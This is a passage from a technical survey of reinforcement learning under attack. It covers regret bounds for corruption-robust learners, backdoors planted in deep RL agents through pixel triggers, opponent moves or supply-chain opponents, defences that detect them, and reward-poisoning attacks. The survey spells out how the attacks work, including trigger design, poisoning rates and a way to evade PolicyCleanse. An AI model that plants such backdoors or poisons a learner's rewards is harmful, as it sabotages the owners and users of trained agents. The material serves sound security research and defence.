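In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) achieved regret of order √T + C, without knowing C, against a weak attacker who can corrupt rewards and transitions. They scale rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. They define the corruption in an episode as H times the largest error the attacker introduces into any one-step value calculation (the reward plus the expected value of the next state).

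The COBE method runs several copies of an algorithm that needs to know the total corruption C, such as UCBVI with wider bonuses, and gives each copy a different guess for C.

1. The first guess is roughly √T, because √T already appears in the bound and a smaller guess wouldn't improve it. For a million episodes, the guesses are about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on.
2. Before each episode, the learner picks a copy at random. The first copy plays in about half the episodes, the second in a quarter, the third in an eighth. Each copy learns only from its own episodes.
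3. A copy that plays in a quarter of the episodes receives about a quarter of the corruption. If C is below 2,000, the second copy receives about 500, and the same calculation gives 500 for every other copy whose guess is correct. All of them can therefore use the same modest bonus, and they learn at similar speeds.
4. The learner divides each copy's total reward by its share of the episodes. If the first copy earned 200,000 in half the episodes and the third earned 70,000 in an eighth, the scaled totals are 400,000 and 560,000.
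5. If a copy with a lower guess falls behind one with a higher guess by more than chance and its permitted regret can explain, the corruption must exceed the lowest guess. The learner drops that guess and restarts the remaining copies.

Suppose C is 3,000. The first copy may receive 1,500, three times what it can withstand, and learn a bad policy. The third receives about 375, which it can withstand. As long as the test isn't triggered, the first copy can't be doing much worse than the third, so its losses are limited even though its guess is wrong. If the test is triggered, the learner has lost at most about √T + C since the last restart. Each restart doubles the lowest guess, so there are only a few restarts.

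With C = 10,000, which makes the earlier bounds useless, √T + C is 11,000. But with the published constants, ten-step episodes and a 5% chance of error, the test's margin after a million episodes is more than 300,000, so the test would miss the difference of 160,000 in the example. The result establishes how regret grows over very long runs but is less informative about a run of this length.

Wei and colleagues also improved the bound to min(1/Δ, √T) + C for cases where one policy beats every other by at least Δ. With √T = 1,000 and Δ = 0.01, the first term falls from 1,000 to 100. The learner's candidate for the best policy is the one that the least cautious copy plays most often. The learner plays this candidate most of the time and occasionally runs a second learner, restricted to the other policies, to check that the candidate is still ahead.

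Researchers have extended the idea to agents that must also respect limits, such as a budget. Stradi and colleagues describe an earlier method for MDPs with such limits that chooses among guesses of C and keeps both regret and violations to order √T + C. They criticise it for being complex and for guaranteeing nothing if the true losses can change arbitrarily.

### Large state spaces

All these bounds, apart from the linear ones, grow with the number of states, so they are useless for an agent whose input is camera images. It has to generalise, usually by regression, and ordinary regression is fragile. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a linear learner with one feature faces actions of +1 and −1 in its first C rounds, and the attacker reverses the rewards in all of them. Afterwards the actions are only +0.01 and −0.01. An observation's weight in the regression is the square of its feature,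 so the learner needs 10,000 uncorrupted rounds to cancel one corrupted round. With C = 100, it chooses wrongly for a million rounds and loses 20,000 in reward. Widening the confidence intervals doesn't solve the problem, because Wei and colleagues proved that regret can still be of order √(CT) even if the learner knows C.

He and colleagues' remedy for linear bandits gives uncertain observations less weight. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extended it to MDPs and nonlinear functions. The extended algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it fits a function that predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. A false reward and a false next state both appear as an error in this sum, so the same weights limit the influence of both.

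A nonlinear model has no simple formula for uncertainty, so Ye and colleagues take all the functions that fit the past data reasonably well and measure how much they disagree about the new state and action, relative to their disagreement about the old ones. They assign a lower weight when this ratio is higher.

The regret depends on the "eluder dimension", which is roughly the number of times in a row that a new observation can still be a surprise given all the earlier ones. For linear functions with d features it is about d. In a linear MDP, the regret is of order

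√(H²d³T) + HdC.

This bound holds against strong attackers if the learner knows C. If it doesn't, it can use a guess of √T, as in linear bandits. Against a weak attacker, Ye and colleagues put their algorithm inside COBE and get the same bound without knowing C. Wei and colleagues' own linear algorithm with an additive C took an impractical amount of computation, and the first term of its bound was of order H · d^4.5 · √T. With ten features, ten steps and a million episodes, that term is about 300 million, far more than the total reward available. The first term of Ye and colleagues' bound is about 316,000.

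### When a fixed share of episodes is false

If 1% of a chatbot's users are malicious, C grows in proportion to T. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can corrupt a share ε of all episodes. After seeing each action and its true result, the attacker can substitute any reward and any next state. For any learner, there is an MDP in which, with probability at least 1/4, it ends up with a policy at least ε/(2(1 − γ)) below the best, however much data it collects. The proof uses two MDPs that have no good policy in common and that the attacker can make look alike. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the unavoidable loss is 0.5 out of a maximum total reward of 100.

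Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to high rewards. Zhang and colleagues studied the natural policy gradient, which fits a linear regression to sampled Q-values and shifts the policy towards actions with high predictions. They found that it already has some protection against corruption. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, corrupting a share ε of the episodes increases the regression's mean squared error by an amount of order ε. The predictions are then off by about √ε, and the final policy's shortfall is of the same order. The learner doesn't need to know ε.

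If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, one corrupted episode can ruin the regression. Zhang and colleagues' Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) therefore adds a filter called SEVER, which fits the regression, measures how strongly each data point pulls on the result, and finds the direction in which these pulls vary most. SEVER then discards the points with the strongest pull in that direction and repeats the process until the variation is small. With this filter, the shortfall is of order ε^(1/4).

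For ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, but both bounds multiply these numbers by large factors. With γ = 0.99 and two actions, even the smaller bound exceeds the highest total reward the agent could receive. The guarantees also hold only if the agent starts episodes from a range of states that covers those a good policy visits. When the agent has to find these states itself, the known bound weakens to order d²ε^(1/7), and the algorithm must be given ε.

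The experiments are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues added the filter to TRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method for neural networks, and trained simulated robots on six tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark. The attacker corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a factor of up to 64, chosen to do the most damage to each learner. Plain TRPO failed on all six tasks, but the filtered version did about as well as TRPO does without an attack. In one demonstration with a factor of 100, TRPO taught a two-legged "half-cheetah" to run backwards, while the filtered version taught it to run forwards.

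On the hardest task, a humanoid robot, plain TRPO withstood factors of 1, 2 and 4, which fits the theory for bounded rewards. The filter caught more of the false data as the factor grew. These tests used three random seeds and an attack with one adjustable number, so they don't show how well the filter would work against false episodes designed to evade it.

### When the true rewards can change too

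In an adversarial MDP, an opponent chooses new losses (negative rewards) for every episode. If the transitions stay fixed, a learner can still keep its regret to order √T. Each policy then reaches a given state with the same probability in every episode, so the learner can use past visits to estimate how well a new policy would have done. If the transitions change arbitrarily, those probabilities change too, and the learner can infer little about other policies from past visits.

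Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, cite two earlier results on learning when an adversary controls both losses and transitions. Achieving low regret is computationally infeasible even if the learner sees all the losses and transitions after each episode. If it sees only those it encounters, its regret over T episodes of H steps is at least of order min(T, √(2^H · T)). For 20-step episodes, this is on the order of a million after a million episodes.

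Jin and colleagues recovered a useful guarantee by counting only the corruption of the transitions. Their regret is of order √T + Cᵖ, however much the losses change, and a method similar to COBE removes the need to know Cᵖ. Changing losses would count as corruption in Wei and colleagues' bound, which could therefore grow in proportion to T. Jin and colleagues measure regret in the altered environment, as Ito does for bandits, and converting their bound to the original environment gives Wei and colleagues' result as a special case.

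The difficulty is estimating losses. The learner divides each observed loss by u, an upper estimate of its chance of visiting the state where the loss occurred, as Exp3 divides by the probability of choosing an arm. If the attacker sends the agent to a state with probability greater than u, the state looks worse than it is. The error in an episode is up to that episode's corruption divided by u, which is very large for a state the learner rarely visits. If the best policy visits that state often, the learner will underrate the policy.

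A bonus that cancels the error would attract the learner to such states, but it would have to match the corruption in each episode, which the learner can't observe. Jin and colleagues instead choose bonuses whose sum covers the total error. They group the episodes by the size of u, so that u varies by at most a factor of two within a group. In each group, the state gets a bonus of 4H/u for the first Cᵖ/(2H) episodes and none afterwards. These bonuses add up to at least 2Cᵖ divided by the group's largest u, which covers all the error the attacker could cause in that group, whichever episodes it corrupts.

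Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, treat a milder case with a method closer to common practice. Their algorithm updates the action probabilities in each state separately. The transitions are unknown but fixed, and the attacker corrupts only the losses, without seeing the learner's random choices. With S states, A actions and a smallest gap of Δ in Q-value, the regret is of order

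U + √(UC), where U = H⁴S²A · log²T/Δ,

plus terms that grow only as log²T. The learner doesn't need to know C. Li and colleagues also measure regret on the corrupted losses, which is why C appears under a square root. The same algorithm keeps regret to order √T if the losses are arbitrary, and does better if they change slowly or if the best policy's total loss is small. However, U is large. With 20 states, ten steps, two actions and a gap of 0.1, it drops below the largest possible loss only after about four billion episodes.

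The table gives the bounds in terms of T and the corruption alone.

| Setting | What is corrupted | Attacker | Corruption level known? | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite states (Lykouris and colleagues) | C whole episodes | Weak | No | C√T + C² |
| Linear MDP (Lykouris and colleagues) | C whole episodes | Weak | No | C²√T |
| Finite states (Chen and colleagues) | Rewards (Cʳ), transitions (Cᵖ) | Weak | No | √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ) |
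| Finite states (Chen and colleagues) | Rewards (Cʳ), transitions (Cᵖ) | Strong | No | √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)² |
| Finite states (Wei and colleagues) | Rewards and transitions | Weak | No | √T + C |
| Low eluder dimension (Ye and colleagues) | Rewards and transitions | Strong | Yes | √T + C |
| Low eluder dimension, with COBE (Ye and colleagues) | Rewards and transitions | Weak | No | √T + C |
| Linear Q-values (Zhang and colleagues) | A share ε of episodes | Strong | No | √ε per episode, or ε^(1/4) if rewards are unbounded |
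| Finite states, arbitrary losses (Jin and colleagues) | Transitions (Cᵖ) | Weak | No | √T + Cᵖ, in the altered environment |
| Finite states, fixed transitions (Li and colleagues) | Losses | Weak | No | U + √(UC), on the altered losses |

### The gap to deep networks

None of these guarantees covers the deep networks that most large systems use. Ye and colleagues' bound comes closest, but Zhang and colleagues note that the eluder dimension is known to be small only for linear functions and closely related ones. Ye and colleagues' algorithm also has to solve each weighted regression exactly and search through every function that fits the data, and training a network does neither.

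Ye and colleagues' definition counts any difference between the model and the environment as corruption, so a network's own errors also add to the total corruption, C. If a linear model with ten features is off by 0.01 at every step, C is 0.01T. With ten-step episodes, the term HdC in the bound then equals T, which makes the bound useless even without an attack.

An agent with low regret can also fail in rare cases. Suppose an attacker teaches an agent to fail completely whenever a certain sign appears, and the sign appears in 100 of a million episodes. If an episode's total reward is capped at 1, these failures add at most 100 to the regret. The best of these bounds allow regret of √T, which is 1,000 here, even without an attack.

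## Hidden behaviour triggered by an observation or an opponent (from 2019)

An attacker who forces a target policy on an agent changes its behaviour all the time, so an owner who watches it work has a good chance of noticing. A backdoored agent is harder to catch because it misbehaves only when the attacker shows it the trigger. Researchers had planted backdoors in image classifiers since 2017, and in 2019 they began planting them in deep reinforcement learning agents.

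### A patch in the corner of the screen

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in agents that were learning to play Atari video games. They set three conditions for a successful backdoor:

- Without the trigger, the agent's expected total reward is within a small amount ε₁ of a normally trained agent's.
- With the trigger, its reward is as low as the attacker can make it.
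- The trigger changes a normally trained agent's reward by less than ε₂.

The third condition rules out images that would confuse any network, poisoned or not.

The trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner of the frame. The attacker sits between the game and the agent and can alter the frames and rewards the agent receives. A stronger attacker, such as a company the owner pays to train the agent, can also replace the agent's actions.

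The stronger attacker forces the target action on half of the patched frames and sets the reward to +1, and forces some other action on the other half and sets the reward to −1. Both rewards are needed because these agents learned with an actor-critic method, in which one network estimates how good a state is and a second network makes an action more likely if it turns out better than that estimate. If every patched frame brought a reward of +1, the first network would learn that patched frames are good whatever the agent does, and no action would turn out better than the estimate. With the even split, and leaving later rewards aside, a patched frame is worth 0 on average, so the target action is better than expected by 1 and any other action is worse by 1. An attacker who can't replace actions sets the reward to +1 when the agent takes the target action and −1 when it doesn't.

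Kiourti and colleagues tested six games and poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%. Agents trained to take a target action when they saw the patch did so on 99% to 100% of patched frames. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, a backdoored agent lost a life after 24 consecutive patched frames on average, compared with 723 for a normal agent shown the same patch. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 frames and the normal one 613. The attacker who couldn't replace actions did almost as well, producing an agent that lost a life after 26 patched frames on average.

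Such a small amount of poison is probably enough because the patch never appears in unpoisoned frames, so the false rewards are the agent's only evidence about patched frames. An attacker poisoning a bandit, by contrast, has to outweigh genuine feedback about the arms.

### Poisoning only the frames that matter

Kiourti and colleagues poisoned frames at regular intervals, including many in which the agent's choice makes little difference. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, poison only states where the target action would do a lot of harm. They define the "attack value" of a state as

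Q(s, best action) − Q(s, target action),

using the Q-values of the best policy in the clean game. If the ball in Breakout is about to reach the paddle, moving right might be worth 5 and staying still 1, for an attack value of 4. If the ball is far away, both might be worth 5. The attacker estimates these Q-values beforehand on a simulator of the game. During the victim's training, it keeps a list of the attack values of candidate states and poisons a new one only if its value ranks near the top.

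The attacker also adjusts the trigger's pixels until training on poisoned frames changes the network's weights in a similar direction to training on clean ones. Ordinary training then tends to reinforce the backdoor, which it might otherwise have erased.

The table compares the two attacks. The attack success rate is the share of triggered frames on which the agent took the target action, and the fall in score is relative to a normally trained agent.

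| Game | Poisoning rate | Success rate, BadRL | Success rate, TrojDRL | Fall in score, BadRL | Fall in score, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 26.8% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| Qbert | 0.002% | 100% | 35.3% | 75.9% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% | 15.9% | 76.1% | 32.6% |

TrojDRL does badly in three of the games, but these poisoning rates are about a tenth of the rate at which Kiourti and colleagues reported near-perfect success. BadRL also needs fewer triggers after training. Cui and colleagues showed the trigger in at most 5% of frames, and in only 0.5% for Breakout.

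Among later attacks of this kind, *BAFFLE* (2022) poisoned stored data, *SleeperNets* (2024) came with proofs of success, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) tampered with the simulator. Defences borrowed from image classification mostly failed against TrojDRL.

### A trigger made of moves

Someone who wants to attack a self-driving car usually can't edit its camera images, but can drive another car in front of it. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor that an opponent activates with its own moves. Their attacker is a dishonest developer who controls all of the victim agent's training and then hands the agent to a user. After that, the developer can influence the agent only by playing against it.

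The trigger should be short because a long spell of odd behaviour by the opponent is easy to spot, but the victim needs dozens of steps to lose a game. Once the trigger ends, the opponent looks normal again, and a victim that reacted only to its current observation would go back to playing well. Wang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Its memory fades within hundreds of steps, so the victim also has to lose quickly.

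Standing still can be a slow way to lose. In a race, for example, a motionless victim may block its opponent's path. Wang and colleagues instead trained a "fast-failing" policy against a normal opponent, with a reward at each step of

c − R,

where R is the game's usual reward and c is a negative constant that penalises every extra step. This policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

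They then combined it with an expert policy by imitation:

1. They wrote a program that follows the expert policy until a flag shows that the opponent has performed the trigger, and then switches to the fast-failing policy.
2. They played this program against an opponent that sometimes performs the trigger, and recorded the program's observations and actions but not the flag.
3. They trained the LSTM to copy the recorded actions.

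A user who inspected the program would see the flag. The LSTM must infer from its observations whether the trigger has occurred, and the rule it uses is hard to read from its weights.

Wang and colleagues tested four games between simulated robots. In Run to Goal, two four-legged "ants" or two humanoids race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a robot wins if it touches its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls. The opponent triggered the hidden behaviour by standing still at the start of the game, or about 60 steps into it in Sumo.

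| Game | Victim wins, no trigger | Victim wins, trigger | Victim loses, no trigger | Victim loses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim's winning rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest fall was in the humanoid race, where ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3% and the opponent won less often than it would have without using the trigger. In that race, the trigger would help an attacker who only wants to stop the victim from winning, but not one who wants to win.

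This backdoor needs far more poison than a pixel patch. In the ant race, the victim still won 44% of triggered games when the poisoning rate was 10%, and 26% when it was 40%. Longer triggers were more effective but easier to see. The victim won 41% of ant races after a five-step trigger and 5% after a 100-step trigger. The evaluation team of TrojAI, a US government research programme, experimented with backdoors in multi-agent learners. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the results as mixed.

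### Weaknesses nobody planted

An opponent can also exploit an agent that nobody has poisoned. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) trained opponents against fixed, normally trained agents in several games. In one of them, You Shall Not Pass, the opponent never stood up. It won by positioning its body so that the victim's network chose bad actions, although a robust victim could have won easily.

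This kind of attacker has to search for a weakness after training, whereas the BackdooRL attacker chooses a trigger in advance and trains the victim to fail when the trigger appears. A tester who finds an opponent that beats an agent therefore hasn't proved that someone planted a backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

Wang and colleagues tried to remove their own backdoor by training the victim further on 1,000 normal games. Its win rate against the trigger rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three types of game and fell by 5 in the humanoid race. Normal games rarely contain the trigger, so the victim had little chance to learn a better response to it.

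*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) first searches for the trigger. The search relies on the victim collapsing once the backdoor is active, even if its opponent does nothing, which is a side effect of fast failure. A new opponent is trained against the suspect agent, whose policy stays fixed. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid, or 40 against an ant, then stands still for 50 steps. Its reward is the negative of the suspect's, plus a bonus of 1,000 if the suspect collapses while the opponent is standing still, or minus a penalty of 1,000 if it doesn't. Collapse means falling over for a humanoid, and for an ant it means a total reward far below what the agent normally gets against a motionless opponent.

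A search can fail because the backdoor doesn't activate from every starting position. Guo and colleagues repeat the search with different random seeds, which change the start of the game, and flag the agent if any search succeeds. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of robot. A single seed exposed the backdoor at least 11.6% of the time for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. With many seeds, the method classified every agent correctly. If seeds are independent, 38 seeds give a 99% chance of detection at the lower rate, and 11 do at the higher rate. In a separate test, three seeds were enough to catch every backdoor, so the detection rate per seed is higher than these minimums for many backdoors.

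The searches found no triggers in clean agents, even though Gleave and colleagues had beaten clean agents in similar games. This is probably because Guo and colleagues' opponent can act for only a few steps and must then stand still, whereas Gleave and colleagues' opponents could interfere until the game ended.

To remove the backdoor, Guo and colleagues take the games in which the suspect agent collapsed and replace each of its actions with one that leads to a higher total reward. They then retrain the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected games and normal ones. The sequences found by the search don't need to match the real trigger, as long as they activate the same behaviour. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than those repaired with Wang and colleagues' method.

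An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the victim fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues built an attack that took 14% to 59% longer to make the victim fail, and it escaped detection in all four games. But the attack became much less effective, because the LSTM had to remember the trigger for longer. In three of the games, the victim did nearly as well as a clean agent.

Newer defences avoid retraining the agent. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers by simulating many sequences of opponent moves and extending those that harm the agent most. When an opponent later makes a move close to a known trigger, the defence plans a few steps ahead and replaces the agent's action. The method needs a simulator but not access to the agent's weights. It detected over 99% of backdoors in humanoids and raised the win rate under attack from 35% to 53%.

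*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's choices with records of clean play, rather than searching for triggers, and overrides some of its actions if the difference persists. In three of the BackdooRL games, this raised the agent's win rate from 16–19% to 37–50%, about the same as without an attack. The records may need updating when the agent meets new opponents, and the paper doesn't test attackers who try to keep the agent's choices close to normal.

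### An opponent that loses on purpose

Developers often download ready-made agents for their own agents to practise against. In the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB) attack, introduced in Liu, Cullen and colleagues' *Fox in the Henhouse* (2026), the attacker supplies only such an opponent, and the developer trains the victim agent. The opponent makes only legal moves and has no access to the victim's rewards, observations or network.

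Legal moves are enough because, in a competitive game, the opponent's play largely determines the victim's reward. The opponent can therefore reward the victim by losing on purpose:

1. The opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it performs the trigger, which is four steps of doing nothing.
2. It watches the victim's next four moves. A small network infers them from changes on the screen, with an accuracy above 99.5%.
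3. If the moves match the behaviour the attacker wants, such as four steps of doing nothing, the opponent starts to lose deliberately. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist. It stops after giving away a set amount of reward.
4. If the moves don't match, it goes back to playing to win.

The victim first makes the moves the attacker wants by chance. Pong has three effective moves, so a learner that chooses at random makes any particular sequence of four about once in 81 attempts. Suppose that doing nothing for four steps lowers the victim's expected reward by 0.3, but the opponent then gives away an extra point about 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, that point is worth 0.82, so doing nothing after the trigger is better by about 0.5. The victim therefore learns the backdoor from genuine rewards, with its learning algorithm working correctly.

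Liu and colleagues report that corrupting 3% of the data gave a peak attack success rate above 90% and reduced the victim's returns by more than 80%. Both figures come from favourable cases. The peak of 91.3% was for a victim with an LSTM in Boxing. That victim's average return fell 84%, from 82.6 to 13.1, when its opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, but only 18% when the opponent spent 10%. Victims without an LSTM saw only the last ten frames and responded to 31% to 35% of triggers in Pong and Boxing. Memory probably helps the attack because the victim has to connect the trigger's four moves with a later reward.

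In the published algorithm, the 3% is the chance at each step that an opponent playing to win will start a trigger. Each trigger lasts four steps, so triggers can take up nearly a tenth of the opponent's play, more than the 3% suggests.

BackdooRL achieved a similar success rate in Boxing (93.6%), but its attacker had to train the victim. In cooperative games, SCAB's attacker reverses the scheme and plays badly whenever the victim doesn't respond to the trigger as intended. The attack had a success rate of 41.7% in a four-player volleyball game. *BLAST* (2025) describes another attack, in which a single backdoored agent undermines its whole cooperative team.

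An owner might notice SCAB from a drop in the victim's score or from the opponent's code. In Pong, a victim without an LSTM averaged 15.3 points when no trigger appeared, compared with 18.9 for an agent trained without the attack. An attacker could avoid this loss by using a trigger probability of 1%, which gave an average of 18.8 and left the success rate almost unchanged at 33.4%. The opponent's code is harder to hide because it has to track the opponent's reward and switch between playing to win and losing on purpose, which an ordinary neural network doesn't do. Wang and colleagues had used imitation to remove this kind of visible switch.

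Removing the backdoor is harder. In the game Surround, 128,000 extra training steps against normal opponents reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%. PolicyCleanse might miss the backdoor because it is designed to detect agents that collapse, and a SCAB victim may pause for only four steps and then resume play. Liu and colleagues tested only extra training as a defence.

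## Attacks on learners and environments the attacker does not know (from 2020)

The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' early work on steering an agent knew every reward and transition probability. Few real attackers would, so earlier results may have overstated the threat. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to promote a product on a shopping site. The seller knows little about the market or the site's ranking algorithm, and so can't calculate the smallest attack that would work.

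### What an attacker gains by watching the learner

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) begins with an attacker who knows the environment, sees a Q-learning agent's current Q-values at every step, and can change each reward by at most M. A non-adaptive attack bases each change only on the state, the action and the next state, so the agent learns in a fixed, altered environment. An adaptive attack also uses the agent's current Q-values.

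Whether any attack can work depends on M. An attacker who adds M to every reward raises the Q-values by M + γM + γ²M + …, or M/(1 − γ), and no attack can move them further in the long run. One action's Q-value can rise by this amount while another's falls by the same amount, so an attacker can't reverse a lead larger than 2M/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues derive three thresholds:

- If M is below (1 − γ)/2 times the best action's smallest lead over the runner-up in any state, the agent eventually learns the best policy.
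- If M is below (1 − γ)/2 times the largest lead that the target policy has to overcome, the attacker can't make the agent keep the whole target policy, though the agent may not learn the best one either.
- If M is above (1 + γ)/2 times that largest lead, a non-adaptive attack succeeds.

The example is a corridor of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives 1, and γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost square. Walking right from there is worth 0.139 more than walking into the wall, so the attack is impossible if M is below 0.0069 and possible if M is above 0.132. The theory does not settle whether the attack is possible between these two values, which differ by a factor of 19, but attacks succeeded in simulations with M = 0.1. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives an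 exact condition for when rewards can be poisoned in linear MDPs.

Non-adaptive attacks can be very slow. In the corridor, the target policy sends the agent right from every square except the leftmost one. An agent that starts next to the goal and follows this policy reaches the leftmost square only through a run of random moves. If it moves left by chance 5% of the time, each extra square multiplies the expected time to get there by about 19. The attacker can't teach the agent anything about the leftmost square until the agent reaches it.

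An adaptive attacker can steer the agent to a chosen state. At each step it works out what Q-value the agent is about to record, then changes the reward just enough to make the desired action's value the highest. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack first teaches the agent to walk to the target state farthest from the start, then teaches it the target action there, and then moves on to the next farthest. The order matters because, in a row of squares with the start toward the right, an agent that had already learned to go right from the second square would have trouble reaching the leftmost one.

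In grid-like environments, the number of steps this attack needs grows exponentially with the number of states the attacker targets, but only polynomially with the total number of states if the targets are few. The attack also needs larger changes. With M = 1 in the corridor, the agent's Q-values disagreed with the target on 30 of 100,000 steps, compared with 9,430 under a non-adaptive attack with M = 0.2. With M = 0.1, adaptive attacks had no advantage. In a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues set M to 2 for both kinds of attack and varied the number of states from 3 to 12. The time needed grew exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found and linearly for the adaptive ones.

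Zhang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on a 10 × 10 grid with two sets of target squares. In the first set, the square farthest from the start began a chain of target squares, so an agent that took the target action there went on to visit the others. The Fast Adaptive Attack was close to the best attack they found for this set. In the second set, the farthest square was in the middle of the chain, and the Fast Adaptive Attack took about 1,000 steps. They then used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to improve the attack, which reduced this to about 500. When TD3 searched for an attack from scratch, it never taught the agent all the target actions, probably because it rarely encountered some of the squares.

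### Making the victims explore

In 2021, Rakhsha and colleagues proposed an attack called U2, for "unknown-unknown", that requires no initial knowledge of the environment or the learner's algorithm. They assume that many learners train one after another in the same environment, as personal assistants might, and that each uses some no-regret algorithm. The attacker uses the first few learners to collect data and attacks the rest.

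During the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. All policies then earn the same on average, but the learner doesn't know this. A no-regret algorithm has to do well in any environment, including one where a particular action is slightly better than the others, and it can rule out that possibility only by trying the action often. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that such a learner tries every action in every state many times. The guaranteed number of tries is higher for a more accurate learner, which helps the attacker.

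The attacker sees the true rewards and transitions throughout, and uses them to work out which environments are still plausible. It then lowers the reward for each non-target action a in state s by

Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + ε/μ_low(s),

or by nothing if this is negative. Q_high is the action's highest Q-value in any plausible environment if the agent follows the target policy afterwards, and V_low is the target policy's lowest value. The last term provides the safety margin ε, where μ_low is the smallest plausible share of time spent in s by a policy that differs from the target only there. The reduction is therefore large enough in every plausible environment. With perfect data it equals the reduction that a fully informed attacker would choose. Exploration stops once it exceeds that amount by no more than a chosen tolerance m.

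Rakhsha and colleagues compare the two attackers by adding the average reward change per step to a penalty λ for each step off the target policy. Suppose the informed attacker's largest change is 1.2, λ is 1, and learners depart from the target on 1% of steps. The bound on this sum is 0.022 per step for the informed attacker. For U2 with m = 0.2, it is 0.024 plus an amount for exploration. That amount approaches zero as the total number of learners grows, because the number needed for exploration grows only logarithmically with the total.

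The attack may need a very large number of learners. With four states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 learners, the published stopping rule requires about 400 million observations of every action in every state. The first learners also train on random rewards and learn nothing useful, which their owners would probably notice.

### Choosing when to poison a deep learner

U2 needs a list of states and actions, so it can't handle a robot with continuous joint angles. Sun and colleagues attacked deep policy-gradient learners, which repeatedly collect a batch of experience and update the policy. Their attacker doesn't know the environment and can alter only a limited number of batches, each by a limited amount.

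The attacker keeps a copy of the learner. For each batch, it computes one update from the true data and one from the most harmful poisoned data it can find, then measures how much the two resulting policies differ. If it can still poison 30 of the remaining 100 batches, for example, it poisons the current one only if the difference is among the top 30% so far. This saves the attack for when the learner is easy to influence.

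To find harmful data, the attacker trains its own value network on the true rewards, which the learner no longer sees after an attack. It then looks one update ahead and searches for changes to the data that would make the resulting policy earn less or bring that policy closer to a target policy. For complicated learners, the attacker tries a small change to each reward in turn, so a batch of 80 steps takes 80 trial updates to improve the attack once.

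Sun and colleagues tested their attack on four learning algorithms, including PPO, with tasks ranging from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to making simulated robots walk. In almost all cases, the attack reduced the learner's reward more than the same attack made at random times. Random changes to rewards sometimes helped the learner. The attack also taught agents to always choose "right" in CartPole and in LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task. An attacker who could switch between altering states, actions and rewards did better than one who could alter only one of these.

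These tests mostly used a white-box attacker that copied the learner's network. A black-box attacker, which trained its own copy on the data the learner received, still succeeded but did less damage. Both attackers have to know which learning algorithm the learner uses. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removed that requirement for attackers who only want the learner to perform badly.

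### A penalty for leaving the target policy

Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for attackers with a target policy. They assume only that an efficient learner spends most of its training taking the best actions or ones close to them. The attacker changes each reward r to

r − M · d(a, target action),

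where d is the distance between the agent's action and the target action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If actions are discrete, d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. This resembles the constant attack on bandits, and the attacker doesn't have to predict anything or store past data.

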